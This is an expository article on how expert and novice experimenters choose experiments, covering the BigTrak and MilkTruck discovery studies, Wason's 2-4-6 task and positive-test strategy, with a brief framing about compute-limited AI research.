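# How expert and novice experimenters choose their experiments

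## What it means to experiment well, and how it has been studied

An experiment is a deliberate change made to learn from what follows. Scientists run experiments for a living, but a cook who tries a cake with less sugar is running one too. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people choose experiments, what they conclude from the results, and how practised scientists differ from beginners. Much of this work bears on whether better experimenters need fewer experiments to reach the answer.

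The question now matters for AI research because AI experiments use computing time, which is expensive and limited. If more capable researchers, human or artificial, learn as much from fewer experiments, a shortage of computing time slows progress less.

Suppose a loaf of bread comes out flat. The yeast may be dead, the flour weak, the water too hot, or the rising time too short. The *hypothesis space* is the set of all the explanations an investigator could consider, and here it holds at least these four. It grows quickly if faults can combine, and these four alone would then give 15 explanations. The true explanation may also be missing from the list. If the oven thermostat is broken, a baker who never thinks of it can test everything else perfectly and still not find the cause.

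The *experiment space* is the set of all the experiments an investigator could run. The baker can keep or replace the yeast, keep or replace the flour, cool the water or not, and give the dough more time or not. That makes 16 possible loaves, and she can bake several side by side. Some are useless as tests. A loaf with all four things put right, for example, will rise whichever of them was at fault, so she can't tell from it which one was. *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), by the psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar, describes discovery as a search through both the hypothesis space and the experiment space.

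### Five measures of efficiency

Research on experimenters uses at least five measures that a reader could take for efficiency: the number of experiments, the number of conditions in each experiment, the information per experiment, the total time or cost, and whether the investigator got the answer right. A condition is one setting of all the factors, so one loaf.

Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. *Expected information gain* is the average number of bits by which an experiment will reduce uncertainty, calculated before the result is known. If exactly one of the four faults spoiled the loaf and all four are equally likely, the baker needs 2 bits to identify it. Replacing only the yeast gives her a one in four chance of a risen loaf and provides 0.81 bits on average. Replacing both the yeast and the flour raises that chance to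 one in two and provides 1 bit.

Suppose two bakers have this problem. Anna bakes four loaves in one afternoon, fixing a different suspected fault in each, and looks for the one that rises. Ben bakes one loaf at a time. He fixes two of the faults in the first loaf to learn which pair contains the cause, then bakes a second loaf the next day to find out which of that pair it is. Anna's plan is sound, but she confuses two loaves on the cooling rack and blames the wrong ingredient.

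| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1 | 2 |
| Conditions in each | 4 | 1 |
| Expected information per experiment | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Hours spent | 4 | 6 |
| Loaves' worth of ingredients | 4 | 2 |
| Right answer | no | yes |

Anna is the better experimenter when judged by number of experiments, information per experiment, or time taken. But Ben uses half as much flour, gets twice as much information per loaf, and reaches the correct conclusion.

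Real experimenters differ in much the same way. In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson asked psychology professors and undergraduates to use a simulated laboratory to find the cause of the spacing effect, the fact that people remember material better when they spread their study over time. Professors who studied memory ran 2.8 experiments on average, professors from other branches of psychology ran 4.8, and undergraduates with higher and lower mathematics scores ran 5.6 and 5.7. The groups with more knowledge were more efficient by that count, but the memory researchers also put more conditions into each experiment than the other professors did. Every group took about the same time, between 34 and 38 minutes on average, though the 40-minute limit on sessions left little room for them to differ. The difference between the two groups of professors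 is based on four memory researchers and six others, and Schunn and Anderson call it marginal.

The correctness of participants' conclusions is also an unreliable measure of how well they experiment. Participants judged two theories of the spacing effect. All four memory researchers rejected the theory that the simulated results contradicted, and far fewer of the other participants did. The program's model of memory broadly followed the other theory, which the undergraduates accepted more readily than the professors. Scoring this judgment against the model would therefore have favored the undergraduates, although the professors had noticed results that the theory could not explain.

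Counting experiments can also make someone who stops early with a wrong answer look efficient. In *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, Dunbar and Klahr (1988) taught people to program a toy robot called BigTrak and then asked them to discover what its unexplained "repeat" key did. The rule was found by 19 of 20 undergraduates but only two of 22 children aged about 8 to 11, though 14 of the children said they were certain they had found it. Researchers must also decide what counts as an experiment. The undergraduates wrote 364 programs, or 18.2 each, but only 304 used the repeat key, and most of the rest were comparison runs without it. Counting each comparison run as a separate experiment, rather than as half of one, makes the same people look less efficient.

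A tidy procedure is no substitute for efficiency either. In *Investigations of a Complex, Realistic Task*, McElhaney and Linn (2011) logged how 148 high-school physics students experimented with simulated car collisions. They scored the logs by four methods, including the total number of trials and the variability of the students' choices. They concluded that students who mechanically varied one thing at a time, or worked through all the options, were less likely to gain real insight into a complex problem.

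### Who counts as an expert

A *novice* in this literature is a person without research training, usually a student or a child. A *domain expert* is a scientist who works in the field the problem comes from. A *task expert* is a scientist who is practised in designing experiments but works in a different field. In the spacing-effect study, the memory researchers were the domain experts, and the social and developmental psychologists were the task experts.

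The category of task expert exists because a direct comparison of scientists with students is hard to interpret. Schunn and Anderson point out in *Acquiring Expertise in Science* that most such comparisons mix skill at experimenting with knowledge of the subject. These comparisons also mix in general ability, because universities choose future scientists partly by their admissions test scores. When a chemistry professor outperforms a first-year student on a chemistry problem, the cause may be her training, her knowledge of chemistry, or an ability she had before university.

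Schunn and Anderson tried to separate these factors. Their two groups of professors had similar careers (17.5 and 13 years since the doctorate, 41 and 36 journal articles) but differed greatly in how much they had published on memory (20 publications against 1.5). A difference between the groups therefore points to subject knowledge. To test the role of ability, they split the undergraduates at a score of 660 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American admissions test. If ability explained the professors' lead in general skills of design and interpretation, the stronger half of the students should have come close to the professors, but it did only very slightly better than the weaker half.

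That is decent evidence, though not proof, that raw ability isn't the whole explanation. Both halves scored above the national median, so the comparison covers a narrow range, and a mathematics test is only a rough measure of general ability. Scientists also chose their careers, and those who dislike designing experiments presumably leave. Comparing students before and after a course in research methods isolates the effect of training better. Schunn and Anderson did this with 22 students who had not yet taken such a course and 41 who had just taken one. Their university required the course of every psychology major, so the two groups were unlikely to differ in how much they liked research.

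The word "different" in the definition of a task expert also calls for caution. Social and memory psychologists read different journals and go to different conferences, but a physicist would see their fields as similar. Skills that carry over between these two fields may not carry over to physics.

### How researchers study experimenters

Most of the evidence comes from undergraduates working on invented problems such as the BigTrak key. The researcher knows the right answer, can easily find participants, can give them all the same preparation, and can record every test they run. But unlike working scientists, the participants don't have years of knowledge about the subject, don't use costly materials, and don't have to wonder whether the question has an answer. Dunbar, in *How scientists think*, complains that the materials in these studies are often arbitrary, and asks how creative thought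 is possible if people reason as badly as the results suggest. The puzzles themselves may cause some of the bad reasoning. When Dunbar and Blanchette, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, listened to scientists in their own laboratories, they heard frequent analogies based on underlying structure, whereas participants in many laboratory experiments on analogy rely on surface resemblance.

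A second approach gives scientists a realistic task. The problem must be one that specialists cannot answer from memory, novices can understand, and experiments can settle. The spacing effect met these conditions. The simulated laboratory offered six variables and almost 400,000 possible settings, and it returned results at once so that participants could learn from one experiment before designing the next. This approach also suits medicine. *Collaborative Scientific Inquiry in a Simulated Laboratory* (Nagarajan, Hmelo and Day, 1999) used simulation because safety, time and cost often keep learners away from real clinical trials. *It's harder than we thought it would be* (Hmelo-Silver, Nagarajan and Day, 2002) compared the strategies of experts and novices in a case study.

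Busy scientists rarely volunteer, though, so the groups are very small. The simulation's designers have also already done part of the scientist's job by choosing the variables, making the measurements reliable, and deciding that the question is worth asking. Participants therefore can't show any skill they have at these tasks.

To see that skill, researchers have to observe scientists at work. Dunbar spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories at a major American university. He found that many new ideas arose in the weekly laboratory meeting, where a scientist presents recent results and colleagues question them and propose further experiments. He recorded these meetings, capturing one discovery as it happened, and interviewed the presenter before and after. The scientists often could not remember the steps by which an idea had developed, which is a good reason to distrust memoirs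 of discovery. Partly for this reason, the meetings gave him a fuller and more accurate record than interviews, laboratory books or published papers.

Observing laboratories makes it hard to judge how efficiently they choose experiments. An observer can describe what a laboratory did over a year, but cannot rerun that year with a different choice of experiment to find out whether a shorter route existed. Dunbar also picked laboratories whose heads were internationally known. Without ordinary laboratories for comparison, we cannot tell whether a habit he found in all four helped cause their success or is simply something that molecular biologists do.

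Historical notebooks record one person's experiments in order over months or years, which is longer than any observer could watch. They survive and attract historians mostly when their owner succeeded. They also contain only what the owner chose to write down, and Dunbar's experience with laboratory books suggests that this may leave out much of the thinking.

Researchers also study experimentation with computer models. They write rules for choosing and interpreting experiments, then run them to see whether they lead to a discovery. KEKADA, described in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (1990), could carry out a complex series of experiments to refine a theory in biochemistry. Such a success shows that the rules are sufficient for the discovery, though not that any scientist followed them. This is more precise than saying that a scientist had good intuition. Failures can be as useful,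 and *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* acknowledges that the program as it stood would not make a good experimental scientist.

### Thinking aloud

Many researchers ask participants to *think aloud*, or say whatever passes through their minds as they work, because a list of the experiments someone ran does not show why that person ran them. The researchers then match the transcript, called a verbal protocol, to the record of what the participant did.

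One of Dunbar and Klahr's undergraduates first supposed that the "repeat" key followed by a number would run the whole program that many times. He predicted that the robot would go forward six units, but it went four. He decided that the key must repeat only the last instruction, ran one test that agreed with this and another that did not, and remarked that the result was strange. After four distinct experiments, he began to state the correct rule, that the number sets how many of the preceding instructions the robot repeats once. A record of his keystrokes alone would include the programs he wrote, but not the failed prediction that made him change his mind.

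Austin and Delaney (1998), in *Protocol analysis as a tool for behavior analysis*, review the conditions under which verbal reports are trustworthy, which the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had worked out. Whether talking changes how well people do a task depends mainly on whether they voice their thoughts or explain them. People who only voice their thoughts are on average about as accurate as people who work in silence, though a few tasks are exceptions. People who have to explain themselves tend to do better than they would in silence, so a researcher who keeps asking "why?" is in effect coaching them. Both kinds of talk tend to slow people down, which is another reason to be careful with the times reported in these studies. Reports given afterwards are less trustworthy, because people forget steps and sometimes invent them.

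In 28% of the BigTrak experiments the undergraduates stated no hypothesis, and it is unclear whether they had none or did not say it aloud. Schunn and Anderson had the same difficulty when many of their undergraduates never mentioned the two theories they were supposed to be testing, so they looked at which factors the students varied first. Students who mentioned the theories began with the factors relevant to them, while those who did not mostly began with the number of repetitions, which was the factor least relevant to either theory and happened to be the control at the top left of the screen.

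## Forming hypotheses: searching memory or running experiments

An investigator has to think of an explanation before she can test it. She can search her memory for one, or she can run experiments and hope the results suggest one. Dunbar and Klahr watched people do both in the BigTrak study.

### The puzzle of the repeat key

BigTrak is a toy tank with a keypad on top. A program for it is a list of up to 16 instructions, each made of a command and a number. "Forward 5" moves the tank about five feet, and "fire 3" fires its cannon three times. Dunbar and Klahr gave 20 undergraduates about 20 minutes to master these commands. The researchers then pointed out the repeat key, which also takes a number, and gave the students 45 minutes to find out how it worked. "Repeat N" makes the tank carry out the last N instructions one more time.

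Nobody began with that idea. The number gives an amount on the other keys, and 17 of the 20 undergraduates first assumed that on this key it gave the number of repetitions. Those 17 disagreed only about whether the tank would repeat the whole program or just the last instruction.

Dunbar and Klahr describe these guesses as ways of filling in a *frame*, a template with blanks. The blanks are the number's role, the kind of thing the tank repeats, where the repeated stretch begins and ends, and how many times the tank repeats it. Changing "the whole program" to "the last instruction" changes what the tank repeats, but the number still sets how many times. To reach the correct rule, a person has to change the number's role to selecting which instructions the tank repeats.

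At least two undergraduates proposed each of eight fully stated rules. For seven of these rules, the table shows what the tank would do after finishing the program itself in each of four possible experiments. A, B, C and D stand for different instructions.

| Rule for "repeat N" | A, repeat 1 | ABCD, repeat 1 | ABCD, repeat 2 | ABCD, repeat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program, N times | A | ABCD | ABCD ABCD | ABCD four times |
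| Last instruction, N times | A | D | D D | D D D D |
| Whole program, once | A | ABCD | ABCD | ABCD |
| Last instruction, once | A | D | D | D |
| First N instructions, once | A | A | AB | ABCD |
| Nth instruction, once | A | A | B | D |
| Last N instructions, once (correct) | A | D | CD | ABCD |

The first experiment can't distinguish between the rules, because they all predict the same result. The second and fourth can't distinguish the correct rule from two others. Only the third has a different predicted result for each rule.

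Dunbar and Klahr divided the experiment space into six regions by program length and the size of the number. The third experiment in the table is in the most informative region, where the program has at least three instructions and the number is greater than 1 but smaller than the program's length. If no two neighbouring instructions are identical, a result from this region fits only the correct rule.

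### How one undergraduate found the rule

Dunbar and Klahr's subject ML, the undergraduate who found his result "strange", solved the problem unusually fast. After his first prediction failed, he wrote a program of four instructions with "repeat 1". The tank repeated only the last one, which gave him the idea that the key repeats the last instruction.

His third program was "forward 2, left 30, repeat 1". The tank repeated the left turn. He said that this supported his theory, which it did, but it fitted the correct rule equally well. For his fourth program he changed only the number, from 1 to 4. If the key repeated the last instruction four times, the tank should have kept turning. Instead it ran both instructions once more. He ran the same program again to make sure.

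By then ML had seen the tank repeat the last instruction in one case and the whole program in another, when only the number had changed. A counting rule cannot explain this, because under that rule the number would change only how many times the tank repeated the same instructions. ML now stated the correct rule, and added that a number larger than the program's length would repeat the whole program. He had not yet run any programs in the most informative region.

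He already had the answer when he ran the last six of his 11 programs, which he used to check the rule and to settle whether the tank counted from the beginning of the program or the end. Measuring efficiency by the number of experiments therefore makes him look less efficient for being careful.

### The dual-search model

Dunbar and Klahr built their account on the Generalized Rule Inducer, a model of how people learn concepts that Herbert Simon and G. Lea published in 1974. In a typical concept-learning task, a person sees examples and has to work out the rule that determines which ones belong to the concept. Simon and Lea treated this as a search among possible rules combined with a search among possible examples. The rules already tried affect which example to look at next, and each example affects which rule to try next. Dunbar and Klahr replaced rules with hypotheses and examples with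 experiments, and named the result Scientific Discovery as Dual Search.

The model has three main processes. *Searching the hypothesis space* must produce a complete hypothesis. The investigator finds a frame, either in memory or by generalizing from results, then fills in its blanks using defaults from prior knowledge or further experiments. *Testing the hypothesis* means designing an experiment, predicting its result, running it and comparing the result with the prediction. To design the experiment, the investigator picks the aspect she most wants to learn about, chooses a setting relevant to it, and then settles the remaining details. *Evaluating the evidence* means deciding whether the evidence so far justifies accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it, or testing it further.

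Investigators in this scheme run experiments for three purposes. The textbook purpose is to test a hypothesis. An investigator who has a frame with an unfilled blank can also run an experiment to fill it, as someone might who thinks the number counts repetitions but doesn't know what the tank repeats. An investigator who has given up on her frame can run experiments without a hypothesis, hoping for a pattern that suggests a new one, though this could easily look aimless to someone who saw only the keystrokes.

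The model is less detailed about where new frames come from. A person might retrieve a ready-made frame or modify one she already has, and Dunbar and Klahr say their model does not distinguish between the two. They also leave the role of memory to later research, although weighing all the evidence so far depends on remembering it.

### Theorists and Experimenters

All but one of the undergraduates found the rule, and they moved from counting to selecting in two ways. Dunbar and Klahr call 13 of them Experimenters, because a result in the most informative region gave them the idea of selecting. They first tested several counting rules, grew dissatisfied with all of them, and then varied the number and the program's length without stating a hypothesis until they saw such a result. The other seven, the Theorists, reached the idea without one. ML fits the description of a Theorist.

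The Theorists averaged 9.3 experiments and 11.4 minutes, while the Experimenters averaged 18.4 experiments and 24.5 minutes. The Experimenters ran an average of about six experiments without a stated hypothesis, and the Theorists averaged fewer than one, which accounts for just over half of the difference in the number of experiments.

This comparison can't show that thinking first halves the number of experiments, because Dunbar and Klahr sorted people afterwards by how they had reached the right frame. People who happened to think of selecting early could stop early and were counted as Theorists, while those who didn't had to keep experimenting until a result gave them the idea, and were counted as Experimenters. The Theorists would have needed fewer experiments even if everyone had used the same strategy and the groups differed only in luck or background knowledge. There is also no evidence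 that the same people would be Theorists on a different puzzle.

The Experimenters also worked with some purpose, and often said what they thought would happen if they changed the number or the program's length. Trickett, Trafton and Raymond (1998), in *Exploration in the Experiment Space*, point out that the Experimenters were eventually as successful as the Theorists, and ask whether orderly data collection might explain this. In their study, undergraduates had to find which of three switches had no effect on a simulated rollercoaster. Some worked through the eight combinations in a regular pattern without saying that they were testing anything. Trickett and colleagues conclude cautiously that systematic data collection may improve performance. That caution seems right, because only one person coded the transcripts.

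### Listing hypotheses before experimenting

The transcripts contained no direct evidence that Theorists had searched their memories for the idea of selecting. Dunbar and Klahr therefore ran a second study to find out whether people could think of the correct rule without any data. Ten new undergraduates had to say how the repeat key might work before they touched it, then what other people might have proposed, and then what the designers might have considered.

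The ten participants came up with an average of 4.2 hypotheses each. Seven thought of the number as a selector, and five stated the correct rule. So some people can find the rule by thinking alone. All ten then solved the problem in an average of 5.7 experiments and 6.2 minutes. The five who had not listed the correct rule found it only after running an experiment in the most informative region, as the Experimenters had.

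The undergraduates in the first study had needed an average of 15.2 experiments and nearly 20 minutes. The ten people who listed hypotheses first needed almost two thirds fewer experiments. That saving would justify a few minutes' thought where experiments are expensive, but the comparison is only suggestive, because the ten were in a separate study and participants weren't randomly assigned to list hypotheses or not. The questions also gave them a hint, since a person who hears that others have proposed "a wide variety" of hypotheses has good reason to doubt the obvious one. In addition, the average for the ten combines five people who had already stated the answer with five who hadn't. A proper test would assign people at random and include a group who got the hint that the obvious rule might be wrong but made no list.

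### Why the same results did not help the children

Only two of the 22 children found the rule, although all of them had spent 45 hours learning LOGO, a programming language. The share of their programs in each region suggests that poor experiments were not the reason.

| Program and number | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction, number 1 or 2 | 15% | 30% |
| Two or more instructions, number 1 | 25% | 21% |
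| Three or more instructions, number between 1 and the length (most informative) | 17% | 17% |
| Two or more instructions, number equal to the length | 10% | 11% |
| Two or more instructions, number greater than the length | 20% | 7% |
| One instruction, number greater than 2 | 13% | 14% |

Programs with only one instruction were nearly worthless, and they made up twice as large a share of the children's programs as of the adults'. But both groups ran 17% of their programs in the most informative region, or roughly two per child and two or three per adult. Unlike most of the children, the adults could work out the rule from a result in that region.

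All 20 unsuccessful children treated the number as a counter throughout. When "repeat 2" repeated a program once rather than twice, some decided that the key repeats things N − 1 or N/2 times. No adult proposed such a rule. Three children ran an experiment in the best region with the number 2 and saw the tank repeat the last two instructions. This result showed almost the whole answer, but they concluded that the key repeats the last two instructions N times. Each revised rule fitted the latest result, but the children did not check it against earlier ones. When they knew that an earlier result conflicted with their rule, they said that the tank *usually* worked that way.

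If a child ran the same type of experiment four times while keeping the same wrong rule, the experimenter even helped by asking what the number was for.

An informative experiment helps only someone who can form the right hypothesis from its result. Calculations of expected information gain start from a list of hypotheses, and in the table of rules above, "ABCD, repeat 2" is an excellent experiment because the correct rule is on the list. If a child's list contains only counting rules, the same result contradicts all of them and leaves the child with no hypothesis. The baker who never thinks of her oven thermostat is in the same position. It is less clear why the children lacked the right hypothesis. Dunbar and Klahr suggest that they may not have had the knowledge to construct the selecting frame, or may not have seen that their results ruled out counting.

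### Starting from a wrong suggestion

In a later study, Klahr, Anne Fay and Dunbar used a computer simulation of the robot and gave each participant a suggestion, always wrong, about how the repeat key might work. Sometimes the true rule belonged to the same frame as the suggestion, so the participant only had to refine the suggestion, and sometimes it belonged to a different frame. Klahr (1994), in *Children, Adults, and Machines as Discovery Systems*, reports that 83% of undergraduates at his own university found the true rule, against 65% of community college students, 53% of children aged about 11 and 33% of children aged about 9. The gap came from true rules that people find implausible, which 56% of the adults discovered but only 13% of the children, and none of the youngest.

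*Are There Developmental Milestones in Scientific Reasoning* (Fay, Klahr and Dunbar, 1990), an early report of this work, also weakens the claim that children's experiments are as good as adults'. It used a stricter standard than the six regions, defining the ideal experiment as the shortest program that could distinguish between the rules, which had three commands and the number 2. Compared with random selection, adults were five times as likely to run this experiment, while children were 1.5 times less likely. The most informative region also contains long, cluttered programs whose results are hard to follow, so children and adults can choose from that region equally often and still differ in skill.

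In the same report, 83% of the adults mentioned what they wanted an experiment to achieve, such as making its result easier to see, compared with 47% of the older children and 20% of the younger children. The younger children mostly talked instead about what they wanted the robot to do, such as move in a square.

Klahr draws four rules of thumb from the study. People should let the plausibility of a hypothesis guide how they test it, focus on one feature at a time, keep results easy to observe, and design experiments whose results have a recognizable signature, as physicists do when they look for the track of a particle. On this task, the last two rules conflict, because getting a recognizable signature means using many different commands, which makes a program longer and harder to watch. Adults balanced such conflicts, while children either ignored the rules or followed one at the expense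 of the others.

### A harder puzzle and two more spaces

BigTrak requires one big insight and takes about half an hour. Christian Schunn and Klahr designed a microworld called MilkTruck to see what changes when a problem needs several insights. A microworld is a computer-simulated system that participants must learn to understand or control. In MilkTruck, participants program a milk truck to perform actions such as delivering eggs or collecting money at six houses. They then have to discover what a mystery command does. The command takes a number N, a black or white triangle, and one of two Greek letters, and it sorts the last N steps of the route. The Greek letter determines whether the steps are sorted by house number or by the order of the actions on the keypad, and the triangle determines whether the order is increasing or decreasing.

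In *Multiple Space Search in Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 2000), half of the 22 undergraduates solved the task, taking between 30 minutes and three hours. Those who gave up had worked longer and run slightly more experiments than those who succeeded. Poor memory can't fully explain their failure, because the software displayed every earlier program and its result.

The participants had a definite hypothesis in only 39% of their experiments, compared with more than 70% on BigTrak. Even the successful participants had one only about half the time. The name of the mystery command gave no hint of its purpose, so at the start they could recall little that would help them form a hypothesis. One of the faster solvers, a physics student, spent his first few experiments just trying to make the command do anything. He later changed only the number between two programs and saw that it determined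 which steps at the end of the route the command affected. The experiment was well designed, but he was also lucky, because all the affected steps in the program he had chosen were in the wrong order, which made the effect easy to see.

Schunn and Klahr (1995), in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, argue that two spaces cannot describe all this, and add two more. The *data representation space* contains the ways of describing a result. Early on, people described MilkTruck results as single steps changing places ("the third step moved to fourth"). Later they described such results as a block of steps sorted by house number, and nobody could state the correct rule without some description of this kind. The *experimental paradigm space* contains kinds of experiment rather than particular experiments. Beginners put together a few houses and items without much thought. Later they developed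 reusable plans, such as five programs that differed only in the number, and could then produce good experiments quickly.

People also adjusted the difficulty of their experiments, writing shorter programs when results confused them and longer ones when they felt confident. A long program can reveal more, but only to someone who can interpret it, so the best next experiment depends partly on how much the experimenter already understands.

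### Is it really search?

If researchers may add a space whenever people do something new, the model can fit any behaviour and explains very little. Klahr mentions other possible spaces, including a space of instruments and a space of ways to communicate results. The philosophical article *How Many Spaces Does it Take to Get to the Center of...* (1998) adds that any model with several spaces is computationally equivalent to a model with one. In BigTrak, for example, one large space could hold every pairing of a hypothesis with an experiment. The article grants that separate spaces may still describe human behaviour better, but rejects the assumption that all the tasks in problem solving share one search mechanism.

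Schunn and Klahr (1996), in *The problem of problem spaces*, had already proposed conditions for adding a problem space. The new space must contain different things and serve a different goal from the existing spaces. People must, at least occasionally, search it at different times and by different methods. A working computer model must also be able to represent it separately. Schunn and Klahr illustrate the point with the letter series O T T F F S S. Most people look for an alphabetical pattern and get stuck. To continue the series, they have to see the letters as the initials of one, two, three and so on. This changes how they describe the data, which is different from proposing another alphabetical rule.

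That is a better answer to the charge of adding spaces at will than to the charge about a shared mechanism. The mathematical equivalence is real but matters little, because a claim about when people change their descriptions can be true or false however many spaces a theorist uses. In MilkTruck, people sometimes tried several descriptions without forming a new hypothesis, and sometimes tried several hypotheses within one description. But this evidence comes from Schunn and Klahr's own coding of what participants said, and when they set out their conditions, they had not finished the computer model that one of them requires.

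Klahr also lists what the account of discovery as search leaves out, including motivation, the exchange of ideas between colleagues, and the choice of instruments. He notes that programs that model discovery mostly start from data that already exist.

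## Choosing a test for the hypothesis you hold

An investigator with a hypothesis has to decide where to look for evidence about it. Suppose the baker believes that her loaves rise with fresh yeast and stay flat with old yeast. She can bake a loaf with fresh yeast and expect it to rise. This is a *positive test*, which examines a case where the hypothesis predicts the effect. She can also use old yeast, do everything else right, and expect a flat loaf, which is a *negative test*. Either test could prove her wrong. People mostly run positive tests, and psychologists long took this as evidence of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour the hypothesis one already holds.

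### The 2-4-6 task

The idea owes much to a puzzle described in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule about how three numbers relate to each other. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers (triples), with a reason for each, and he told them each time whether the triple fitted. They kept a written record, so they did not have to remember earlier answers. Wason asked them to use as few triples as possible and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they found the right one, gave up, or reached the 45-minute limit.

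The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 students announced it correctly the first time. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing by two", and one never announced a rule. Ten more were right on their second announcement, and 21 had found the rule by the end.

One first-year student who failed began with 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103, all of which fitted. She wrote that the numbers could "hardly have any other connection" and announced that each number was two more than the last. Told that this was wrong, she tried 1-5-9, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. That was also wrong. After three more evenly spaced triples, she announced the averaging rule again in different words, saying that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third.

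Her last four triples before she gave up were 7-9-11, 11-12-13, 12-9-8 and 77-75-71. The last two were unevenly spaced, but they were also decreasing, so the answer was no, as her rejected rule would have predicted. A triple such as 1-2-10, uneven but increasing, would have shown her that the spacing did not matter.

A third-year student solved the puzzle in nine minutes. She also started with even numbers, but then tried 2-6-10, 6-4-2, 2-6-8, 8-54-98 and 1-17-23. Only 6-4-2 failed to fit the rule, which suggested that order mattered. She could drop the condition of equal steps when 2-6-8 fitted, and the condition of even numbers when 1-17-23 fitted.

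The students whose first rule was right wrote an average of eight triples before announcing it, and those whose first rule was wrong wrote an average of 3.7. Counting experiments alone would again make the students who were wrong look efficient. Some of them may have stopped early because Wason asked for as few triples as possible.

Wason concluded that most of the students had collected cases that agreed with their rule instead of trying to eliminate it. He compared the attitude the task demands with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to falsify their hypotheses. He also considered that the students may have been used to number puzzles with only one right answer, or may have found "increasing numbers" too trivial to consider. These explanations could account for a first wrong announcement, but they are less convincing for the nine students who made two or more.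 In more than half of cases, the triple that followed a wrong announcement still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. Three students repeated a rejected rule in new words, which he likened to blaming a failed spell on its pronunciation.

### When a positive test can prove you wrong

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that a preference for positive tests, which examine cases expected to show the effect, is not in itself confirmation bias. People can seek disconfirmation by testing a case they expect to lack the effect, or by testing the case most likely to prove them wrong. Popper recommended the second strategy, but psychologists had mostly counted uses of the first. Wason designed his task so that the two strategies coincide.

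Whether a positive test can falsify a hypothesis depends on how the cases the hypothesis covers overlap with the cases the true rule covers. These two sets of cases can be related in five ways. In the table, the hypothesis is always "increasing by two" and the true rule changes.

| How the hypothesis relates to the true rule | True rule | Can a positive test falsify it? | Can a negative test falsify it? |
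|---|---|---|---|
| Lies wholly inside it | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2-4-7 fits |
| Partly overlaps it | Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 does not fit | Yes: 4-6-2 fits |
| Surrounds it | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 does not fit | No |
| Shares nothing with it | Impossible here, since 2-4-6 fits both | Yes, every time | Sometimes |
| Is the same | Increasing by two | No | No |

Wason's students were in the situation in the top row. Every triple that increases by two also increases, so a positive test always gets a yes and can never show a student that her rule is too narrow. To learn that, she has to test a triple that breaks her rule and find that it fits the true one. If the true rule is instead "consecutive even numbers", her rule is too broad, and she will never discover the mistake by running only negative tests.

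An investigator usually doesn't know which row describes her situation, but she can still compare how likely each kind of test is to expose an error. Suppose there are 1,000 possible items. Her hypothesis and the true rule each cover 100 of them, with 50 in common.

| | Fits the true rule | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the hypothesis | 50 | 50 |
| Not covered by the hypothesis | 50 | 850 |

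In a positive test, the investigator picks at random one of the 100 items that the hypothesis covers. Fifty of these do not fit the true rule, so the chance of falsification is 50%. In a negative test, she picks at random one of the other 900. Fifty of these do fit the rule, so the chance is 50/900, or about 5.6%. She should therefore expect to need about two positive tests to find an error, or about 18 negative ones. There are 50 errors of each kind, but those that negative tests can find are spread among 900 items instead of 100.

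More generally, if the hypothesis and the rule each cover a fraction *p* of all items, the hypothesis wrongly includes as many items as it wrongly leaves out, and a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely as a negative test to expose an error. In the example, *p* is 0.1 and the ratio is nine. Positive tests have the advantage whenever the effect occurs in fewer than half of the cases, and Klayman and Ha argue that investigators mostly study such effects. For example, fewer than 1% of people have schizophrenia, so a researcher with a theory about its causes will learn more by examining people the theory picks out than by searching for missed cases among everyone else.

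This advantage depends on the hypothesis covering about as many cases as the true rule, and the one Wason's students held covered too few. About one in six triples of different numbers is in increasing order, which is rare enough to favour positive tests, but "increasing by two" covers only a tiny share of those. An investigator who suspects that her hypothesis is too narrow should therefore test outside it, even when the effect is rare. A near miss such as 2-4-7 is better than a random choice because it changes one feature of a triple that fits, so if the answer is yes, she knows which condition to drop.

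Klayman and Ha defend positive testing, but their argument does not justify the confidence of a student who announces a rule after three answers that fit it, because too many other rules predicted the same answers. ML, a subject in the BigTrak study, was in the same position after his third program.

### Which mistakes matter

Investigators may also care more about one kind of mistake than another. A manager who fears hiring incompetent people should check on the applicants she judged competent, which is a positive test. A doctor dealing with a dangerous infectious disease should worry more about missed cases and re-examine people who tested negative. Negative tests can also be burdensome. A university would have to admit some students it expected to fail to find out whether its admission criteria wrongly exclude good students.

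People sometimes choose the wrong test because they rely on positive tests by default. In another of Wason's puzzles, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants see an E, a K, a 4 and a 7. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the claim that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The E and the 7 are the right cards, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would disprove the claim. Most people choose the E and the 4, or the E alone. When researchers changed the claim to "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19", many more people checked the beer drinkers and the people under 19. Klayman and Ha conclude that people can abandon the default when they can tell from familiar circumstances which mistake to look for. If so, a domain expert may choose better tests than a novice simply because she knows how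 things in her field usually go wrong.

All the answers in these puzzles are reliable, unlike many laboratory results. If an answer may be wrong, a single failed prediction no longer refutes a hypothesis. Gorman (1994) describes versions of the 2-4-6 task in which he told participants that up to 20% of the answers might be wrong. When no answers were wrong, 79% of participants found the increasing-numbers rule. When 20% of the answers were wrong, only 13% found it, although they repeated their tests to check. Unlike Gorman's participants, scientists can also improve their procedures to reduce errors.

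### Telling people to disconfirm

*When Falsification Fails*, by Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, summarizes a series of experiments from 1980 in which Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants to try to prove themselves wrong. The participants did propose more triples meant to disconfirm their rules, but they were no more likely to solve the problem. Teaching people to consider several hypotheses did not help either.

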